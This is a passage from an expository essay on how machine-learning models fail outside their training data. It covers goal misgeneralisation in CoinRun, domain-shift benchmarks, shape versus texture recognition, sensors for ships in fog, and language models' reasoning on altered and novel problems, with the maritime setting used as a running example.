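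Li and colleagues determined which materials were well covered by compressing the features to two dimensions and estimating the density of training data around each test point. Balestriero and colleagues showed that this kind of compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the division did predict where the models failed, which would be unlikely if it were only an artefact of the compression.

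The same mistake is easy to make with ships. If developers remove every tanker from the training data and the policy still avoids tankers, this may only mean that the policy represents vessels by length, speed and course, and that the bulk carriers still in the data have values similar to those of tankers. Removing every vessel that fails to give way would be a harder test.

### Skill without the intended goal

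In all the experiments so far, the model's predictions or answers got worse. A policy that acts over many steps can fail in another way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such policies, called agents, to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, but the levels varied in other ways, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a route.

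Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies expertly, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, the reward had been the same whether an agent learned to go right or to get the coin.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. It differs from the problem of a badly designed reward because the training reward was correct. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the policy has wishes. A formal test compares two probabilities of a recorded path $\tau$: $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, which assumes that the policy is directed at some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, which assumes that it is not. Goal misgeneralisation means that the intended reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)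 > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed to a path toward the goal's old location, and about 7 percent to a path that got stuck. The calculation is impractical for larger environments.

Other games gave similar results:

- **Maze with cheese.** The cheese was always in the top right corner in training. When it moved, the agent still went to the corner.
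- **Maze with coloured objects.** The agent had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour won over shape, as in the videos of moving balls.
- **Keys and chests.** Only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. In training, keys were scarce. When they were plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use before opening the last chests.

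The exact goal an agent has learned is hard to identify. The algorithm used in the CoinRun experiments trains two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall where levels end, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An actor that had learned to seek the wall would have stopped there, but this one went straight through in all 114 cases, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

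Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, the agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin after training only on levels with the coin at the end, but it was allowed to keep learning in the test levels, without any reward there, which requires access to the new situation in advance.

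A navigation policy could fail in the same way. Suppose that every simulated voyage ended at the eastern end of a strait. The policy might learn to go east while avoiding traffic. If the destination were then moved to the northern shore, the policy might sail past it without a collision, and tests that count only collisions would miss the failure.

### Telling the failures apart

Most of the failures in these experiments belong to one of five types.

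| Failure | Clearest case | How it might look on a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Linear continuation | Feedforward networks on curves | The model predicts 0.75 miles to stop from 20 knots, and the ship needs 1.0 |
| Retreat to the average | Rotated digits and noisy photographs | The policy holds course before a strange vessel, because most recorded ships held course |
| Copying the nearest case | Videos of a moving ball | The model predicts that a drifting ship will move at the usual speed of traffic |
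| Reliance on a shortcut | Long outputs in SCAN, which always came from long commands | The policy expects small vessels to give way, because in training they usually did |
| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | CoinRun | The policy avoids every ship on the way to the wrong place |

The types require different tests. An engineer can distinguish linear continuation from retreat to the average and copying the nearest case by pushing the input further out and seeing whether the output keeps changing or settles. The latter two are harder to tell apart. The forecasts of strong cyclones fell back toward familiar intensities, which fits either. Retraining with many more weak storms could show which is happening, because it would lower the average without changing the strongest familiar storm. To find a shortcut, a tester must first suspect it, then separate two features that always occurred together.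 Pursuit of a wrong goal usually involves a shortcut too, but the tester has to examine the whole voyage to find it, since each manoeuvre may be faultless.

The hydrogen compounds fit none of the five neatly. The models applied a relationship that holds for most elements but not for hydrogen, and more data made the error worse.

All of these experimenters knew what they had removed, and they usually removed one thing at a time. A ship that enters a new strait may meet faster traffic, different habits and a worse radar picture at once, and the developers may not know which of these the training data lacked. The experiments' error rates do not carry over either. The 67 percent rate of implausible videos depends on which combinations the experimenters withheld, and it does not measure how often a ship will meet a comparable gap. The networks were also mostly small and trained from scratch, while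 many current systems start from a model that has already learned from a huge amount of other data, so outsiders often cannot establish that anything was withheld from them.

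## Tests on data that shifted without an experimenter's design

When researchers can't remove a known part of the data, they can compare a model's performance on data from different sources, called domains. They train the model on data from some places, times or cameras, then test it on held-back data from the same sources and on data from a source absent from training. For example, a developer might train a ship detector on harbour images from Singapore, then test it on other images from Singapore and on images from Rotterdam.

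Nobody chose the differences between the two harbours. Rotterdam has different ships, weather and light, and perhaps a different camera, so the developer cannot tell from a lower score there which of these caused it. The images may also be harder for any detector. The developer could check this by training a second detector on images from Rotterdam. If it also scores poorly there, unfamiliarity is probably not the main problem.

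### Following the same recipe twice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could to avoid any shift. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students did the labelling that paid students had done for the first version. The researchers then tested models from a decade of research on the old and new images.

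Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

Recht and colleagues divide the change in error into three parts. Written as an increase, it is

$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'}).$$

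$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test images, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates in the whole populations that supplied them. The last part is chance variation from sampling the images, which is only about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images. The first part measures how far researchers had tuned their models to the old test images. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If tuning were the main cause of the difference, the newest models would have improved on the old images without improving much on the new ones.

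The remaining explanation is the middle part, a difference between the two populations. Recht and colleagues restored the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. So a small difference in how people clean the data can change accuracy by ten points. If the people labelling harbour images throw out blurred pictures of distant boats, a detector tested on the remaining images will seem more accurate than it is.

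Recht and colleagues also conclude that more accurate models are more robust, because their accuracy falls by fewer percentage points. The conclusion changes if robustness is measured by the relative increase in errors. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while an older method's less than doubled, from 14.4 to 26.9 percent. The better model still makes far fewer errors, but an engineer who relied on its original score would underestimate the number of missed vessels by a larger factor than with the older method.

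*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) measures how confusing each image is by how strongly a model's output points to wrong classes. It finds that shifted test sets contain more of the confusing images. One cause is a background that usually appears with another class. For instance, a network may mistake an aeroplane photographed over water for a ship, because sea backgrounds usually appear with ships. Combining several networks helped when a background was linked to several wrong classes.

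### Other hospitals, camera sites and drawing styles

Later collections used larger shifts. Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS in 2021 from ten real-world data sets, including satellite images, tissue slides from different hospitals, and online comments that mention different groups of people. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), large performance gaps remained on these natural shifts, even for methods that did very well on artificial ones.

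By then, many researchers had proposed special training methods to close such gaps. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, which tested 14 methods on seven image data sets under the same conditions. Most of the gains that earlier papers had reported came from inconsistent testing. Neither DomainBed nor WILDS found a method that consistently beat ordinary training, which minimises the average error across all the training data.

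PACS, one of the DomainBed data sets, contains seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. These are some of the accuracies in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

| Training method | Photographs | Sketches | Average of all four styles |
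|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 95.8% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| CORAL | 95.1% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| SAGM | 96.4% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| GMoE | 98.9% | 76.7% | 87.3% |

IRM applies the idea of causal invariance by looking for features that have the same relationship to the answer in every training style. It did worse here than ordinary training. Newer methods do better on average, so the pessimism of 2020 is partly out of date. But GMoE, which has the best average, does no better on sketches than ordinary training. It also changes the network by dividing work among several sub-networks, so the training method may not explain all of its improvement.

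### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also had higher accuracy on shifted data. When they plotted one against the other, with one point per model, the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern they called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, restate the definition. For some slope $a$ and small margin $\epsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

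$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon.$$

ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into 1 and 97.7 percent into 2, so improving from 84 to 97.7 percent counts as much as improving from 50 to 84.

If the pattern holds, a developer can choose between detectors using only images from the home port, because the best detector there will probably be the best elsewhere. The developer still won't know whether it is good enough, since all the detectors may lose ten points or more elsewhere.

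Many researchers also took the pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. If the most accurate models got their scores mostly from shortcuts, which fail on shifted data, the line would slope downwards.

### Models trained on the web

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web, scores highly on the standard shift benchmarks without training on them. The obvious explanation is that its training data is varied. The web contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a sketch that is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on photographs is ordinary for CLIP. If this is right, CLIP is no better at extrapolating than such a model, and it scores well because the benchmarks require less extrapolation from it.

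However, the high scores alone don't show that variety caused them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that CLIP's training data may have included the benchmarks. It also found that the domains within each benchmark are similar to one another, which suggests that the tests are too easy for large models. It proposes a harder test that first adapts CLIP to ImageNet and then evaluates it on data with larger visual changes and different classes.

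CLIP's advantage could also come from the number of images it was trained on. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to train the same network on equally large collections, some narrow and some varied, after removing copies of the test images. The video experiments in the previous section did not separate variety from quantity either.

If the benefit comes from varied training data, more web photographs of ferries in sunshine will do little for a detector that has to find an unlit boat at night.

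### Groups on which better models do worse

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on an important group falls. Suppose a developer tests two ship detectors on 1,000 images from a new port, 900 taken by day and 100 by night. The first finds the ship in 80 percent of the day images and 60 percent of the night images, or 78 percent overall. The second finds it in 90 percent of the day images but only 40 percent of the night images, or 85 percent overall. If the second detector was also more accurate in the home port, the pair fits the pattern called accuracy on the line, even though the second detector misses 20 more ships at night than the first.

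Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such groups in real benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each data set and recorded which shifted images each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to find a group of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with their accuracy on familiar data. They then checked each group on models that had not been used to select it.

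In one benchmark of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, models were trained on images from three sites and tested on a fourth. Across all 6,122 images from the fourth site, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new site was 0.89. In a subset of up to 1,000 of those images, it was −0.77. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining images were more like the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

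The largest such group made up 6 percent of the sketches in PACS, about a quarter of the wildlife images, about half of the online comments and over 70 percent of the chest X-rays in a hospital data set. Salaudeen and colleagues counted any group with a correlation below −0.3, which is a lenient threshold because a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation between models. The correlation in the X-ray group was stronger, at −0.60.

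Salaudeen and colleagues have two good answers to the objection that a search for the worst group would find one in any data. Randomly chosen groups kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the groups are not just the hardest images. Checking on separate models also makes it unlikely that the result is a fluke of particular models. But the method picks images by how models respond to them, so a developer can act on the result only if the images share something recognisable, as the infrared pictures do. They also softened their claim between versions, writing in the preprint that accuracy on the line is "often" a product of averaging over unlike images and in the published abstract that it "can be".

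The line relating familiar to shifted accuracy can also slope downwards for a whole test set. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with coloured digits, where colour is a shortcut, and with satellite images. Familiar and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. The two still rose together if training stopped before the model fitted the wrong labels exactly. Wrong labels are a realistic problem for ship images, because a developer who labels them automatically from AIS positions will sometimes attach the wrong vessel to a picture.

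Choosing a different benchmark may not help, because results on one may not carry over to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one shortcut benchmark did poorly on another. They advise developers to use the benchmark most similar to their own problem. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found similar inconsistency in tests of language models. Once accuracy on familiar data was accounted for, better results on one shifted test sometimes went with better results on another and sometimes with worse results.

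A developer without correct answers from the new port can try to estimate accuracy from a model's confidence or from how often several models agree. According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods of this kind fail where a shortcut links groups to answers. This makes them least reliable for the failures a developer most needs to find. On groups without a strong shortcut, their estimates followed the true accuracies fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

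### Recognition by shape

A benchmark score also doesn't show which features a network uses. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported that surface texture was as strong a cue as shape for the networks it tested. The networks responded to short pieces of an object's outline, but not to how the pieces fit together.

Networks still have this weakness. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others kept only the texture, such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved the details but destroyed the overall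 shape. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and all of them did worse than people on the silhouettes.

An experimenter designed the *iScience* images, so they don't show a natural shift, but they are useful here because only one kind of information changes at a time. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, also from 2026, used a different design, filling the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five leading networks named the object correctly by its shape in 35 percent of trials and by its texture in 27 percent. People told to go by shape were right in 87 percent. The networks received no such instruction, but they still score well below the people even if both kinds of answer count as correct.

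*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes the gap as structural, meaning that more data or larger models won't close it. Comparing existing networks can't establish that, because a network trained differently might close it. Commercial systems that handle both images and text may already be better at this. *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (University of Auckland, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects, in a study whose pictures included an outline of a banana and a silhouette of a bear. They were bad at seemingly simpler tasks, such as comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines.

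### Cameras at sea

Fog may be a natural version of the silhouette test. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, review how bad conditions affect ships' cameras and give a standard formula for haze:

$$g(x) = f(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)).$$

Here $f$ is the brightness of a point in clear air, $g$ is its brightness in the hazy image, $A$ is the brightness of the haze, and $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. All brightnesses range from 0 to 1.

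As haze thickens, a ship's outline stays visible longer than its surface detail. For example, a dark hull might have a brightness of 0.3, a lighter patch on it 0.4, and the sky 0.9. If the haze is also 0.9 and only a tenth of the light gets through, the hull becomes 0.84, the patch becomes 0.85, and the sky stays at 0.9. On a camera with 256 brightness levels, the hull and sky now differ by about 15 levels, but the hull and patch differ by only two or three, which image noise can easily hide. A network that relies on detail might therefore lose the ship while a lookout could still make out its shape. This would need to be confirmed on ships, because the shape studies used everyday objects.

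Darkness multiplies every brightness in the image by a small number, so noise matters more. Rain adds bright streaks, and snow covers parts of the scene. Glare and the ship's own motion degrade the image further, and several of these conditions often occur together.

Small craft are hard to detect even in clear weather. A 6-metre boat one nautical mile away is only five or six pixels across in an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. It is about two pixels across in a thermal image with the same field of view and a typical width of 640 pixels.

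Ships carry other sensors partly for this reason, but each has its own weakness:

- **Thermal cameras** work at night, but heavy rain and warm backgrounds interfere with them.
- **S-band radar** copes best with bad weather, but it separates objects by range only to within 10 to 30 metres and is poor at detecting small ones.
- **X-band radar** is better at detecting small boats and buoys, but suffers more in rain and snow.
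- **AIS** is largely unaffected by weather, but crews can switch it off or send false signals.

A small boat with no transmitter, on a night of heavy rain, is a hard case for all four at once.

Images of such cases are scarce, so many developers make them by applying the haze formula to clear pictures or by training a generative model to change the weather in an image from fair to bad. The second approach works best with pairs of images that show the same scene in both conditions, which are hard to collect. Models that learn without pairs can distort the edges of objects, a serious flaw if only the edges remain visible in fog. Most of this work also concerns roads, and methods meant to handle bad weather can fail when the setting changes too. Liu and colleagues warn that haze-removal methods developed on other scenes may misjudge haze at sea, where water and sky look alike.

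The Weather-OD system trains a separate detector for each kind of weather and selects one to suit the conditions. This should help in fog or rain if the system identifies them correctly, but it is unclear how well it would work in mixed weather that matches none of its detectors.

Liu and colleagues list benchmarks for restricted visibility among the field's open challenges, so developers have no agreed way to measure how much accuracy a detector loses in fog. Adding artificial haze to clear test images would isolate the effect of the haze, but real fog also changes the traffic and how ships behave, so developers also need enough real images. If a test in a new port has 10,000 images but only 100 show a small boat in fog, the error rate estimated from those 100 has a margin of 14 percentage points either way, by Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater if all 100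 are frames from a video of the same boat.

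## Language models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text, and usually trained further to answer questions. The largest learn from much of the web, plus books, code and other material that their developers seldom list. The experimenters who withheld strong cyclones or certain ball speeds knew exactly what their training data lacked. Outsiders don't know this about a leading language model, so they can't tell whether a test question is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, name this secrecy as the main obstacle to testing such models directly.

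Suppose someone asks a model which of two crossing vessels must give way, and it answers correctly. Seamanship manuals have printed that question for decades, so the correct answer doesn't show whether the model is repeating the manuals or applying the rule to the positions it was given.

Researchers have tried three imperfect substitutes for knowing a language model's training data. They have altered familiar tasks so that the remembered answer is wrong, but the alteration may make the task harder for anyone. They have written new problems, but these may resemble thousands of old ones. They have also trained small models from scratch on data they know completely, but a small model may not behave like a large one.

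### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In the crossing example, a tester could add that, for this question only, the vessel with the other on its port side gives way. The reasoning is no harder, but the textbook answer is now wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on altered tasks of this kind, which it called counterfactual. One was arithmetic in base 9, where the digits run only from 0 to 8, so 27 + 62 = 100.

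Wu and colleagues also asked simple control questions to check whether a model understood the changed rule. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, usually passed these checks, but it and the other models still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the usual versions. In most cases they did better than chance, so they had learned part of the general skill.

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, attributed such weaknesses to how the models are trained. Since a model learns to predict text, it should do better on tasks that are common in its training text than on equally difficult rare ones. One of their examples was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and is popular online because applying it twice restores the original. Moving each letter 12 places is no harder but much less common. McCoy and colleagues also thought it remarkable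 that a system trained to predict the next word could do rot-13 at all.

Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still show the weakness to a small degree. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. These errors made up less than 1 percent of all answers. The failure rate on altered puzzles alone must be higher, because most of the questions were not of this type.

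### A language with two operations

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on an artificial language of letter strings, so they knew every training example. The language had two operations. Rot-13 turns APPLE into NCCYR, and the other operation moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each model had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string before the answer. Writing out steps like this is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

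The models were always right when tested on the same pairs of operations they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which moves a letter twice. Only 0.01 percent of the answers were right, although the intermediate string was right every time. Whenever the first operation in training was a move, the second was rot-13, so the model probably learned to apply rot-13 after a move.

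A correct answer can come with written steps that don't follow the instructions. Another model was trained only on rot-13 followed by a move, then tested on the reverse order. Its answers were all right even though its written steps were all wrong, because it applied the operations in the order it was trained on, and the order of these two doesn't affect the result.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

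Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. They got similar results with models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and similar trends after further training two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the artificial language. They also prove a bound on the error that grows with the difference between the training and test distributions but, like the bounds discussed earlier, doesn't imply that a model must fail.

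I doubt that the result carries over to the largest models.

 

Training data with only three pairs doesn't show that any operation can follow any other, whereas data from much of the web includes an enormous variety of operations in many combinations. The video models described earlier did much better on new combinations when their training included more combinations. One category in Kelly and colleagues' test covers arithmetic, sorting and changing strings by rule. For 98 percent of the questions in that category, the best model answered all four versions correctly on all four attempts at each.

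Zhao and colleagues also found that a model quickly learned the missing pair when that pair made up about 0.015 percent of the examples in further training. If such a small share is enough, an outsider can hardly rule out that a large model's secret training data contained the examples it needed.

### Harder, recombined and inventive problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems and their answers, and used them in *OMEGA* to separate three ways a problem can be new.

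| New problem | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure |
| Recombined | Find the greatest common factor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Inventive | Count five-letter words by listing cases | Count words in a case where listing is impractical |

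The inventive example asks how many $n$-letter words can be made from three different letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. Listing the cases becomes impractical as $n$ grows. But the only impossible words are the three that repeat one letter $n$ times, so the answer is $3^n - 3$, or 240 when $n = 5$.

Four leading models from early 2025 solved nearly all of the easiest problems and almost none of the hardest. Allowing up to 32 attempts helped with moderately hard problems but not with the hardest. These results are weak evidence about how models handle novelty, because harder problems are also longer. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without error only 37 percent of the time, even if every step is familiar. On one type of matrix problem, DeepSeek-R1 also devoted less of its working to calculation and more to guesses as the problems grew, although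 its calculations were accurate.

Sun, Hu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 problems at a time. The results differed by type of problem:

- **Harder.** On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points.
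- **Recombined.** Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69 percent, but accuracy on problems that needed both usually rose by only a few points. It did not rise at all for the polynomial example in the table.
- **Inventive.** Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. On the matrix problems it started at 70 percent and fell by 30 points, apparently because training had reinforced the usual method.

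These problems were new only relative to the 1,000 training problems. Sun, Hu and colleagues did not control what Qwen had learned before.

In a follow-up, *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried to remove that doubt by inventing a programming language. They based it on an old browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding it only for complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. So they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs worked. Then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

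The model had learned to do something it could not do before, but the same method failed on a harder family of problems. Although the language was new, the ideas behind it were less new because the game resembles the simple abstract machines in computer science textbooks.

In another experiment, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It trained on one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. When two were combined, it succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time, up from almost never before training. Success on inventive problems again stayed near zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that recombination worked better here than in OMEGA because a programmer can join two pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems required merging two methods into one.

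Both studies trained small models on a few thousand problems at most, so the largest systems may not fail on inventive problems as these models did. Unsolved problems in mathematics test the largest systems more directly.

### Proofs that no training text contained

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In June 2026, Howlett's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reported on results that seemed to challenge AI's promise in this area. On 3 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the problem was still open, and warned that a mostly AI-generated solution was increasingly realistic. Five days later, OpenAI announced a proof (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium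 Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a fluid that starts at rest, moves under a smooth outside force and blows up. The method is to choose the flow first and then define the force as whatever the equations require:

$$f = \partial_t u + (u \cdot \nabla)u - \nu \Delta u + \nabla p$$

Here $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure and $\nu$ the viscosity. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while $f$ stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that narrows as it speeds up. Its speed grows slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time left before the speed becomes infinite, but its volume shrinks so fast that the energy in its core tends to zero. On its own, this vortex would need an infinite force near its edge. Two families of small waves carry momentum through the fluid and cancel the infinite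 part.

In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) described further results. With heavy AI assistance, Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved blowup without outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for Navier–Stokes. The third result in the title, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, is a famous conjecture related to prime numbers.

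No published text contained these proofs, so the models cannot have copied them. But outsiders don't know everything that went into the models. Buckmaster had entered drafts of earlier work with Alpöge into OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing a rumour about their progress. Buckmaster says that in a call two days before the announcement, OpenAI said its model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer a question about training. Even if the drafts influenced the model, they could not have supplied the finished proof, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet proved the Navier–Stokes theorem.

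### Do language models only recombine?

These proofs refute the claim that "models only interpolate" if it means that their answers stay close to particular training examples. The claim was already doubtful if it means that new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data, because the convex hull test fails even for small photographs.

A defender can restate the claim as recombination, meaning that models produce new arrangements of known parts but no new parts. The Navier–Stokes proof partly fits this. OpenAI's paper lists earlier methods for following waves through a moving fluid and for using oscillations to produce a required stress. Human researchers had also pioneered the general approach. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, notes that Alpöge and Buckmaster's results from September build on work by Diego Córdoba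 and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the debate that followed over how much people and machines had each contributed.

But the restated claim is useful only if it rules something out. Every proof combines known rules of inference and nothing else, which is why a computer can check it. If any arrangement of known parts counts as recombination, no proof could contradict the claim, and it would apply equally to human mathematicians. Sun, Hu and colleagues use Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example of how people combine skills, in contrast to the models they tested. By that standard, the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of achievement they found those models lacked in 2025.

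A narrower, testable version predicts that models can combine familiar methods but will fail when a problem requires a different one. The small models did fail this way on inventive problems. It would be surprising if a system that can construct the Navier–Stokes flow could not find $3^n - 3$, so their failure was probably due more to their size and narrow training than to a limit of language models in general. Running the inventive problems on current models would help to settle this, as would having specialists judge which steps of the new proofs count as new methods.

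The proofs are also a poor guide to how reliable a single answer is. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and software checked the finished proof. A search like this can discard failed attempts. If one independent attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. A ship, by contrast, can't discard a wrong turn. A policy that handles 999 encounters in 1,000 correctly has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake in the next 1,000.

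### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure this second kind of performance. They arranged the 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants, which might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. At least three out of four people had solved each original. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, and Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of the questions private so that future models are less likely to be trained on them.

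Each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 answers lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
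|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five best models averaged 97 percent on a single try and 86 percent when all 16 tries had to be right. If their errors had been random, the 16-try average would have been about 60 percent. It was higher because many of the errors were on questions that a model failed almost every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5 percent of questions right four times in a row, only slightly below its single-try score.

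However, failing one question is a weak predictor of failing its close variants. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8 percent of individual questions correctly four times in a row. If failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, its family score would be $0.938^4$, or 77.4 percent, not far below the actual 80.5 percent. When models fail a family, therefore, they usually have the skill it tests but get one version of the question wrong.

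Different models often fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers. The developers' training data may share a gap, or that version may be hard for this type of network, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the training data.

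About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misread images, mostly because models mistook position or direction or miscounted objects. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its family score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. The small gain on visual tasks would matter if a language model had to steer a ship from camera images.

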